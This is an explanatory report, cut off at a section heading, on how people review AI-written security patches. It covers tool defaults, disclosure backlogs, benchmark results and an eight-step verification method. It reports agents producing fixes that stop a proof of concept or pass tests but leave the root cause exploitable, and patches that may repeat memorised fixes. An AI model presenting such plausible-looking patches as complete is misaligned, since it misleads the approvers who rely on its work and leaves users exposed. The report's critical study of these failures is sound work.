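# Human validation of AI-generated security fixes: technical correctness and business context

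## From a reported vulnerability to a fix in use

A software vulnerability is an error in code or settings that lets someone do something the system's owner didn't intend to allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on a server. A fix, or patch, is a change to the code or settings meant to remove the vulnerability. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Researchers found the flaws, developers wrote the fixes, and other developers reviewed the changes and accepted or rejected them. AI agents (language models that can read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps) now do a large part of the work of finding flaws and writing fixes. People still make most of the decisions to accept or reject changes, and they have far more proposed changes to review than they used to.

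### The steps of a repair

One example is a flaw in aiohttp, a Python library for sending and answering web requests. In June 2026, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who were using OpenAI's models to examine open-source projects, privately reported several problems in the library. One of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, was that a cookie's scope could widen after a program saved and reloaded it. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website asks a client program to store and send back, often to prove that a user has logged in. Its scope is the set of addresses that may receive it. If the scope widens, the program may send the proof of login to a server that should never receive it.

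The process starts with a report to the maintainers, who run an open-source project and decide what enters its code. Inside a company, the report would go to the team that owns the software. Someone then has to reproduce the flaw, usually with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the vulnerability and so shows it is real. For the cookie flaw, a PoC might store a narrowly scoped cookie, save and reload it, send a request to an address outside the scope and check whether the request includes the cookie. Agents can do this step too. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, Google's security agent, CodeMender, confirms a vulnerability by building the customer's code and running a successful exploit against it in an isolated environment.

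Diagnosis comes next. The root cause is the error that makes the vulnerability possible, and it may be far from the code where the problem appears. aiohttp would leak the cookie when it sends a request, but the mistake is probably in the code that saves or loads cookies, where the restriction is lost. Blocking only the address used in the PoC would be a symptom fix, which would stop the known PoC but leave the root cause in place. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how an agent does this work at OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds open-source programs unexpected inputs until they crash. OSS-Fuzz now passes the crash details and source code to the agent, CodeMender, which investigates several explanations in parallel before it writes a patch.

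The fix then goes through automatic tests. Regression tests are existing tests that check that old behaviour still works after a change. Maintainer tests, which a project's own developers write alongside their fix, check for the behaviour those developers intended. An approver reviewing an AI-written fix for a new flaw usually has no maintainer tests to run, because the maintainers have not yet fixed it. Agents partly fill this gap by writing their own tests. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a procedure in which the agent reruns the original PoC, runs new and existing tests, checks that legitimate uses still work and tries nearby ways around the fix. A fix that passes the available automatic checks is called plausible, whether or not it is correct.

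The change then becomes a pull request, a proposed code change that someone must accept, or merge, before it joins the main code. After the merge, the maintainers still have to release a new version, and users have to install it before they are protected. The aiohttp maintainers wrote and merged fixes for all eight reported problems within hours, seven of them within one five-hour window.

### Where a person can stand

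The aiohttp maintainers took the most demanding role and wrote the fixes themselves. When an agent writes the fixes, a person can instead read the changed lines and test results and approve each fix before merging it. Each additional fix adds to the reviewer's work.

Supervising a stream of fixes takes less time per fix. The supervisor sets the rules, watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. OpenAI documents such a mode for CI/CD, the automated pipeline a team uses to test and release code. In a single run, the agent scans a change and keeps working until every finding has either a verified fix or an explanation of why the agent could not fix it. A person still merges the result, but may have many fixes to read at once.

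An auditor is the person least involved in the individual fix and examines a record of what the agent has already done. Auditing goes with automatic application, which means putting a fix into use without anyone approving that particular fix. The practice is older than today's agents. In *Assistive vs Automatic Remediation*, Simon (2024) cited security software that quarantines infected devices or closes cloud storage to the public, but considered unsupervised changes to application code risky. Simon, who headed product marketing at a remediation software vendor, gave as one reason that security systems often lack the business context behind a finding.

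### What the tools of 2026 do by default

The main commercial tools stop before the merge. According to OpenAI's help article *Codex Security*, the tool of that name proposes a patch for human review and does not change the code automatically. In the workflow described in OpenAI's developer guide, Codex writes the patch without touching the user's working copy, and the user reads every changed file before applying the patch locally and running the verification. A person must still close the finding after a successful verification, and the patch still goes through the team's normal code review. OpenAI also recommends running its AI code reviewer on these pull requests, which adds a check but not another human reviewer.

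Anthropic's *Claude Security*, in public beta for enterprise customers, requires human review and approval of every patch before it ships. The tool puts each fix on a branch, a separate version of the code, so the main version stays unchanged.

Google opened CodeMender to customers in preview on 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that developers manually review and approve its patches before any code enters the repository. CodeMender delivers each patch as a diff, a listing of the changed lines, and does not push code to production. According to Google Cloud's product page, developers review, approve and apply the patches themselves, although the page also carries the slogan "Eliminate manual verification and patching".

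Google's arrangement for open-source projects is less settled. OSS-Fuzz attaches CodeMender patches to eligible reports for enrolled C and C++ projects unless a project opts out or restricts AI-written code. Google engineers read the proposed patches first, but Kilian and Ingram describe this as "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. Once this review ends, the maintainer may be the first human to look at the patch.

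GitHub enables AI-suggested fixes by default more widely than other vendors. Copilot Autofix is on for every repository that uses CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, unless an administrator disables it (*About autofix for code scanning*). The tool suggests one fix for an alert and leaves the user to review and apply it. A newer agentic version, announced in July 2026 in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, explores the code, writes a fix, reruns CodeQL and opens a draft pull request, typically after two to four minutes. The rerun covers only CodeQL's standard code-scanning queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's own queries. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, cautions that the suggestions may be incorrect, incomplete or insecure and tells users to test them before merging.

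These defaults all determine where the tool stops. A customer can still set up its own pipeline to merge any pull request that passes the tests, and no default determines how carefully a person reads the proposed fix.

### Why approval became the bottleneck

When an agent can draft a fix in minutes, most of the delay is in waiting for someone to judge it. There is also more to judge. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in 2026 up to 9 November.

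Anthropic's figures show a queue forming. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws. Anthropic itself also reports flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of those reports on a dashboard, and a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list preserves the totals from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
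|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, while the number of unpatched vulnerabilities tripled. A lower count of fixes has had more publicity. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's finding that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 vulnerabilities as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why this count differs from the higher figure of 629. The lower figure is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas the higher one includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is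 the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its analysis with an advertisement for its own products.

Most reports have no fix on either count, but slow approval explains only part of this. According to VulnCheck's table, 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, which left maintainers less than two months to act on many of them. An unpatched report may also be waiting for someone to reproduce it, write a fix or prepare a release. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, so some describe no real vulnerability.

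Human review is also scarce before a report is sent. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings by November, and Anthropic calls this human triage "the rate limiting step". Its response includes *OSS Scanner*, an opt-in service that sends maintainers reports no human has reviewed, so they receive reports sooner but must sort them themselves. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, VulnCheck found that maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's published rate of 94.2 per cent valid findings covers only those the outside firms had reviewed, so it does not contradict VulnCheck's figures. Before trusting a report, an approver should therefore check whether a human reviewed it before it was sent.

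Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time between reporting a serious flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30, and to 45 for lesser flaws, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so bugs no longer stay secret for months. The company concedes that this may put more pressure on maintainers and says it will send a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible. A maintainer may therefore have a month to decide whether to use an AI-written fix.

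### Patch the Planet

The aiohttp reports came from Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits ran with OpenAI. In its first week, Trail of Bits engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, the Go programming language and PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They sorted the AI findings before maintainers saw them and submitted proposed changes along with the bug reports. Maintainers merged 37 of the 64 pull requests and closed 19 of the 51 public issues with a fix.

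Those numbers are not an acceptance rate for AI-written security fixes, because the pull requests included new tests, scanning tools and ordinary features, and many of the unmerged ones were still in progress. Trail of Bits also cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the effort, which few maintainers could arrange for themselves.

In one project that week, the model took less than a day to build a complete fuzzing laboratory, a set-up for feeding a program many unexpected inputs. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. The firm now says the labour-intensive part of security work comes after discovery, in tasks such as confirming a finding, rating its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept.

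### Does it work, and is it wanted here?

Whoever approves a fix must determine whether it works, meaning that it removes the root cause and leaves legitimate behaviour intact. Tests and PoCs help with this. Whether the organisation wants a technically correct fix is a separate question that depends on business context: costs, policies, contracts, intended uses and accepted risks.

Suppose a company has two internal sites that accidentally rely on aiohttp's widened cookies to keep staff logged in. A correct fix would lock people out of one of them. The company might postpone the fix until it has repaired its login system. In the meantime, it could rely on a compensating control, a safeguard already in place that reduces the danger, such as a network rule that lets the program contact only the company's own servers. If an accountable manager decides, with reasons, to leave the weakness in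 place, it becomes an accepted risk.

Open-source maintainers also make such decisions. Anthropic's count of valid findings includes "won't fix" cases, which are real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model (the attacks it is meant to resist). According to OpenAI's guide, Codex should ask before guessing a product policy. But an agent can ask only if it recognises that a policy is at stake, and in the example of the two internal sites, nothing in aiohttp's code would reveal that.

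## How often AI-generated fixes are wrong

Leading coding agents get security fixes wrong from less than 3 per cent to about 75 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The rates differ so much mainly because researchers apply different standards for a working fix, but also because they choose different flaws and give the agents different information.

Agents now do very well by the easiest standard. According to Meta (2025), an early Google system that used language models to repair crashes fixed 15 per cent of the cases in Google's own data set. In 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a collection of known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the Codex test for *PATCHBENCH* and argued that its result was misleading.

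SEC-bench accepts a fix if the program no longer crashes on one supplied proof-of-concept input, so a patch that stops the crash without fixing its cause can pass. Shen and colleagues found evidence of this in the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside those functions. On these tasks, 64 per cent of Codex's patches changed a function in the crash stack and still passed.

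### PatchBench: harder flaws and stricter checks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make such shortcuts harder. It has 213 tasks from 32 open-source C and C++ projects, and each task is based on a real vulnerability whose repair lies outside the crash stack. They moved each flaw into the newest version of the project that could still contain it, then renamed variables and restructured the surrounding code so the old fix would no longer apply. They also wrote a reference fix for every task by hand.

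Each of the 11 agents in the study received the code, the crash report, the PoC, and the commands to rebuild the program and rerun the PoC. The agents had no web access, and most had a budget of five dollars per task.

The researchers used fuzzing to generate test inputs for each fix. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the version with the reference fix became additional proofs of concept (PoCs). Fuzzing that started from the original PoC produced most of them, with a median of 33 per vulnerability. Inputs that crashed neither version represented ordinary use. To count as correct, a fix had to stop every crash, cause no new memory errors on the ordinary inputs and produce the same output as the reference version. It also had to pass every unit test that the reference version passed.

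The table gives the percentage of tasks on which selected agents met each requirement. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenHands is an open-source framework that can run different companies' models. Atlantis was one of the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that automatically find and fix vulnerabilities.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC | Stops all PoCs | Preserves behaviour | Meets all requirements |
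|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

An approver usually sees a fix only after it has stopped the PoC, so the error rate among those fixes matters most. Of the 207 such fixes from Codex, 81 (39 per cent) failed a later check, as did 42 per cent of those from Claude Code. Across all 11 agents, judging fixes by the original PoC alone made the success rate look 1.83 times as high as it was.

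Even the stricter checks let some bad fixes through. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1 per cent still left part of the root cause in place. Subtracting those lowers the best score from 59 to about 55 per cent. To see whether the checks had also rejected good fixes, the researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs, and all 18 were faulty.

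Every agent failed on the same 67 tasks, nearly a third of the total. The spending limit doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. When the researchers raised it to 25 dollars, Codex improved from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, with no gain after the first 15 dollars. However, they ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so the results don't show how the models would perform at a higher setting.

These scores apply only to flaws that cause errors a sanitizer, a tool that detects faults such as invalid memory access, can catch while the program runs. A missing permission check would not normally trigger one. The tasks are also hard by design. The developers' repairs lay outside the crash stack in all of PatchBench's tasks, compared with only 31 per cent of those in SEC-bench. PatchBench's scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often agents fail on an ordinary mix of bugs, but they are good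 evidence that passing the PoC test does little to show that a difficult bug has been fixed.

### Fixes the model may have seen before

SEC-bench scores may also be high because the vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. A model may have read a fix during training and reproduced it. It could not do this for a newly discovered flaw, because no fix exists yet.

Shen and colleagues estimated how often agents' patches were memorised by measuring how closely each one resembled the developers' patch. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four weighted comparisons: the words of the code (0.3), the same words with extra weight on the programming language's keywords (0.3), the structure of the code (0.2), and the way data moves through it (0.2). They treated any patch scoring above 0.75 as probably memorised.

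On SEC-bench, 22.0 per cent of Codex's patches exceeded that threshold, as did 27.7 per cent of Claude Code's and 24.3 per cent of those from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On PatchBench, which uses altered code, the shares were 0.0, 1.4 and 0.9 per cent.

Similarity to the original fix doesn't prove that a model remembered it, because two programmers who understand a missing bounds check may well write the same line. When the models were given only the vulnerable code and its immediate context, an average of 11 per cent of patches exceeded the similarity threshold, against 25 per cent when agents could explore the whole project. Shen and colleagues suggest that more context helps a model recall the old fix, but it may instead help the model find the right one. Either way, a high score on old, public vulnerabilities is weak evidence of how well a model will fix new ones.

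### FLAWED: six complex vulnerabilities

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the new research unit at password manager company 1Password, avoids the problem of old fixes by using flaws that were only weeks old. It tests six vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, which affected the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Spring AI framework and Google's Gemini command-line tool. All were serious, and the official fix for each had to change several files, functions or code paths.

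The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways: writing a patch in one attempt, revising it with the help of an automatic check, and exploring freely. For each vulnerability, they wrote nine prompts that varied in how complete and accurate their information was. They ran every combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

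The results appear in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

- 26.0 per cent of patches removed the vulnerability without wrongly changing the program's behaviour or adding a new flaw.
- 20.1 per cent removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

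Most fixes in the last group didn't work. In *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia, 山下 (2026) writes that 51.5 per cent of all patches left the original vulnerability open and 4.5 per cent introduced a new one, with some overlap.

Some of the apparent successes were also fragile. According to 1Password, more than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, attackers could send input to a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, but a different input might still get past that filter. A proper fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

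### Models grading models

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, not people, graded most of the 6,080 patches. Mierczuk and colleagues had each patch graded by a fresh session of the model that wrote it and by the other model, and averaged the two results. They hoped this would balance the models' biases, but if both models miss the same kind of error, averaging can't correct for it.

The most detailed criticism of the grading is flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post that accuses the company of deliberate deception. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, but its technical points come largely from the paper itself. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9 per cent of the time.

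The Linux vulnerability, known as Copy Fail, shows how the grading could go wrong. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a miscount by a single position, which they corrected in the next change. The graders' model answer was the uncorrected first fix. The researchers later compared the code directly and found the same error in 248 of 783 AI-written patches, of which the graders had caught 24. If each of the other 224 counts as a new vulnerability, the overall rate of new vulnerabilities rises from 4.5 to about 8 per cent.

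The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. About 40 per cent of the patches that followed the right general design moved the error to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these patches.

Both known mistakes made the models look better than they were. They don't show which way the remaining disagreements between graders and people went, so lowering the 26.0 per cent figure may not correct it.

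### The dispute over the study

Other objections are that the study made the models look worse than they are. Wheeler sets out the main ones in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The study covers only complex vulnerabilities, which the researchers stated clearly but news summaries often left out. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.8, though higher settings were available.

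The headline figure of 26.0 per cent is an average over good and bad instructions. 1Password reports 31 per cent clean fixes with carefully checked, correct guidance and 15 per cent with incorrect guidance. The flyingpenguin post cites 65.0 per cent and 15.2 per cent from the paper for the same two conditions. It calls these "fix rates" without defining them, so the higher figure may include patches that changed other behaviour. It is unclear from the published accounts whether 31 or 65.0 per cent applies to an agent given a well-researched diagnosis.

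Wheeler takes several of these objections from *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, a review that Trail of Bits published on 15 September 2026. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 per cent) blocked the exploit that the agents had been given, excluding cases where the model seemed to have used the official fix.

The 86 per cent figure is much too high as an estimate of correct fixes, and Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls it far too generous. The 97.3 per cent on SEC-bench has the same weakness. Graders in the 1Password study judged that only 48.5 per cent of patches had closed the original vulnerability, and that fewer had done so without side effects. Some of the gap may come from poor grading or from the different sets of patches, but PatchBench found a similar gap with checks that ran the code.

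Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and Mierczuk and colleagues criticise two of that project's patches in their paper. 1Password launched its research unit with the paper. Hussain (2026) adds in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three of the paper's authors had Trail of Bits as their previous employer. Hussain also used to work there.

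Hussain objects more to the paper's standards than to its final number. The paper contains arithmetic errors and internal inconsistencies, cites only 19 sources, and claims there is very little earlier work, although Meta had published a benchmark on the same subject in 2025. It also describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". These faults are reasons to treat the paper's general claims with caution, but they don't show that any particular patch worked.

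1Password revised the paper on 26 October. The new title narrows the claim from frontier models' patches in general to those for "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". The company now says that it meant to model plausible constraints on developers, including default settings, cost limits and incorrect guidance, and that critics think these may have held the agents back. It proposes testing stronger verification next. Hoodlet is not an author of the revisions, and the headline figure remains 26.0 per cent.

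The two versions also differ on what the researchers expected. In the original paper, they predicted that models would fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30 per cent of the time. 1Password's web page now gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67 per cent. Because one version predicts frequent failure and the other frequent success, a reader can't tell whether the result surprised the researchers.

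1Password has published its testing software and all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, so independent experts could regrade a sample, preferably from the attempts with correct guidance and permission to run tests. The results would be more useful to an approver than either the 26 or the 86 per cent figure.

In the study, these models often produced a patch that looked finished but was not when given a complicated new vulnerability, ordinary settings and imperfect information. This does not establish a general failure rate for either model. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 56.8 per cent of tasks on PatchBench, which also uses hard flaws but has different instructions and checks.

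### Different flaws, different rates

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested a wider range of flaws with a much simpler set-up. Al-Maamari asked a model for five patches for each of 64 known vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of flaws in Java programs. One attempt failed for technical reasons, which left 319 patches. The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the flaw type, but it couldn't explore the project, run tests or revise its answer.

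The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in its introduction but Gemini 3.0 Flash in its description of the experiment. Both belong to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and the model was not working as an agent, so the results are weak evidence about the commercial tools of late 2026.

Only 79 patches, or 24.8 per cent, compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. Another 42 did not compile. The largest group, 164 patches, left the vulnerability open and failed at least one functional test. The median patch still passed 99.9 per cent as many tests as the human fix did, so these programs were not necessarily badly broken.

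For an approver, the 33 patches that passed every functional test but left the program exploitable are more worrying. They made up 10.3 per cent of the total, and a team that ran only its regression tests would have missed the problem.

Success varied with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Patches | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 40 | 45% |
| Unsafe handling of external data in XML files | 25 | 40% |
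| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 25 | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a user's browser) | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% |
| Input validation | 40 | 0% |

Because each vulnerability had five attempts, the samples contain far fewer flaws than patches. The 20 patches for permissions come from about four flaws, so one unusual flaw could change the rate considerably. The order still makes sense, because a programmer can often see from the code why a loop never ends, but has to know what the application is for to decide which inputs or users it should accept.

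Al-Maamari also found that the model scored lower on vulnerabilities whose human fix was larger, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.331 between fix size and score. The length and complexity of the vulnerable code made no significant difference. A small change in a complicated file may therefore be easier for a model than a larger change across simple ones.

Al-Maamari also concludes that asking the model to revise a failed patch would be unlikely to help, because almost no patches came close to success. The experiment doesn't support this. Its security score is zero for any patch that leaves the exploit working, however close the patch came, and the experiment didn't let the model revise its patches.

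### Simple, local fixes

Many security fixes change only one line or a few neighbouring lines. Wheeler writes that AI can be especially good at these once someone has told it what needs fixing, but gives no success rate. None of the studies above measures one either. PatchBench and the 1Password study both exclude such fixes.

SEC-bench gives an upper limit on the rate of correct fixes. In 208 of its 300 tasks, the developers' fix touched the crash stack, so the place to repair was at least close to where the program failed. Codex failed only about eight of the 300. Even if all eight were among the 208, it stopped the PoC in about 96 per cent of them. The true rate of correct fixes must be lower, though nobody has measured by how much, because some of those patches would fail stricter checks and others may have come from memory.

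An approver should therefore not apply the 26 per cent from the 1Password study, or even the 59 per cent from PatchBench, to a one-line bounds check. An organisation's own records would provide the best available figures for its routine fixes. To get these figures, 1Password suggests running its testing software on vulnerabilities that a team has already repaired and comparing the AI's patches with the known fix.

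### Newer models and different tools

These studies don't cover the newest models, but PatchBench allows a comparison between generations because Shen and colleagues ran several models in the same OpenHands framework. GPT-5 met all the requirements on 42.3 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 58.2 per cent. The share of fixes that stopped the original PoC rose only from 96.2 to 98.1 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement would have been missed by checking the PoC results alone.

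A newer model will probably do better again, so the best current tools are likely to fail less often than the published rates. But another improvement as large as the last one would still leave about a quarter of PatchBench tasks unsolved.

The success rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2 per cent of the tasks in Codex and 29.6 per cent in RoboDuck, another leading entry from the AI Cyber Challenge. RoboDuck ends its run if a patch can't be applied and no earlier one is in place, and it also lets the model give up. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore not enough to predict how well the product will repair code.

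### How often human fixes fail

Human developers also write faulty fixes. The best-known study, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011), examined post-release bug fixes in four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were incorrect, depending on the system. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks running at once, the share was 39 per cent. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

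The AI studies include more recent examples of faulty human fixes. The kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an error. According to a flyingpenguin post, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, wrote their own fix instead of using a patch from Trail of Bits, and their fix allowed a client to crash the server. The post describes this as a human success rate of zero for two, but both cases came up because something had gone wrong, so they can't provide a rate.

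Shen and colleagues also found faulty human fixes while building PatchBench. One change to the graphics library Skia, recorded as the fix for a memory error, left the root cause in place. It changed the format of the test inputs, so the PoC no longer triggered the crash. The researchers discarded such cases but don't report how many there were.

Codex failed 41 per cent of PatchBench tasks, but comparing that figure with Yin and colleagues' 15 to 24 per cent doesn't show that people are about twice as reliable. Yin and colleagues studied bugs of all kinds, most of them unrelated to security, and counted errors in fixes that had already reached users. Shen and colleagues chose difficult vulnerabilities and tested each patch before any developer had read it. A fair comparison would give developers and agents the same vulnerabilities and put both sets of fixes through the same checks. Neither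 the PatchBench nor the 1Password researchers included such a group of developers.

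## Checking that a fix closes the hole and keeps the software working

According to Wheeler's guide, which OpenSSF (2026) announced, an AI-written fix may close only a special case of a vulnerability, introduce a new vulnerability, or interfere with the software's correct operation. Wheeler offers tips on verifying fixes but warns that they are not guarantees. An approver can check for all three faults in eight steps, each of which combines automatic work with human judgement.

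| Step | What a machine can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the flaw on the old code | Build the old version and run the PoC | Confirm that the result is a security problem and not an ordinary bug |
| 2. State the root cause in one sentence | Trace the failure and propose an explanation | Check the explanation against the code |
| 3. See whether the change touches the root cause | List the changed functions | Decide whether the sentence is still true after the change |
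| 4. Rerun the PoC and variants of it | Generate and run many variants | Think of attacks that cause no crash, and follow up unclear results |
| 5. Search for the same error elsewhere | Find similar code | Decide what counts as the same error |
| 6. Run the regression tests | Run them on both versions and list the differences | Judge any change the agent made to a test |
| 7. Try valid inputs near the dangerous ones | Generate inputs and compare the outputs | Decide which behaviour the project intends |
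| 8. Look for new weaknesses and unrelated edits | Scan the new code and flag changed test or build files | Reject edits that the fix doesn't need |

An approver who works out the root cause before reading the fix has an independent explanation to compare it with.

### Reproducing the flaw

A proof of concept (PoC) that doesn't work on the unpatched code can't show whether the fix works. In *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation asks people who report flaws to verify that the PoC works and that it demonstrates a vulnerability, not just a bug. Telling the two apart requires someone who knows how people use the software. A crash in a tool that only its owner can run may be harmless, while the same crash in a web server could let a stranger shut it down. The foundation also notes that a model may refuse to build an exploit, in which case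 a person has to do it.

An automatic check also needs a way to record that a PoC failed to run. The repair system in *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) records each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test programs count as inconclusive, and a fix gets no credit for them. With only the first two categories, a fix that broke the build could look like a success because the exploit no longer worked.

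A PoC can also run normally without reaching the flaw, as happened when a Skia change altered the format of the test inputs. The approver should therefore check that the PoC still reaches the code that contained the flaw after the fix. A log of the functions that ran is usually enough to confirm this.

Some flaws depend on timing and don't appear on every run, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran each PoC ten times and required every run to finish without the crash. Their scripts counted only crashes related to the vulnerability, so a program that rejected a malformed input with an ordinary error message could still pass.

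### Stating the root cause: mruby

Shen and colleagues describe an agent's attempt to fix CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby (a small version of the Ruby programming language). The vulnerability shows why the place where a program crashes can be misleading.

mruby first compiles a program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and then runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. When a call has 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. When there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide whether to read separate values or an array, so both parts of mruby must apply the same limit.

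For one kind of assignment, the compiler started packing values at 14 positional (unnamed) arguments. It should have started at 13, because a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two more slots. With 13 positional arguments, it left all 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it should not have touched. The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, although the error was in the compiler.

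An approver could state the root cause as "With 13 positional arguments and a keyword argument, the compiler fails to pack the arguments into an array." mruby's developers fixed that failure. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, in the virtual machine, that the first argument was an array. The PoC stopped working, but the compiler still failed to pack the arguments.

The agent's fix left two problems. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had protected only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the invalid read. Also, if the first argument was an array, it passed the new check. The virtual machine then unpacked that array as if it were the whole list of arguments, and the program continued with the wrong values. Users would find this harder to notice than a crash.

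Agents can do much of the tracing needed to find a root cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes another mruby flaw, in which the compiler lengthened an instruction from two bytes to three after it had already set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of the longer instruction. Codex wrote its own tool to display the bytecode, noticed the one-byte shift and repaired the compiler. Kumushi, an agent the researchers designed to find root causes, only added a guard at the crash site.

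An agent can explain a vulnerability correctly and still write a fix that doesn't match its explanation. In the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file could declare a block size that didn't fit its number of channels, which made a loop write past the end of a buffer. Codex worked out the exact rule for rejecting such files when the program opens them. After reading more of the code, it dropped most of the rule and guarded the writes inside the loop instead. An approver has to compare the agent's explanation with the lines it changed.

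OpenAI recommends giving Codex the "expected invariant", a condition that the code must always satisfy, along with the reproducer and the affected files. For mruby, the invariant would be that the compiler and the virtual machine always use the same rule for when to pack arguments.

Checking a fix can take a long time. Wheeler quotes an argument from the 1Password paper that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask the agent for its evidence, such as a trace showing where the bad value first appeared, because checking a trace is usually quicker than producing one.

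### Judging whether the change removes the root cause

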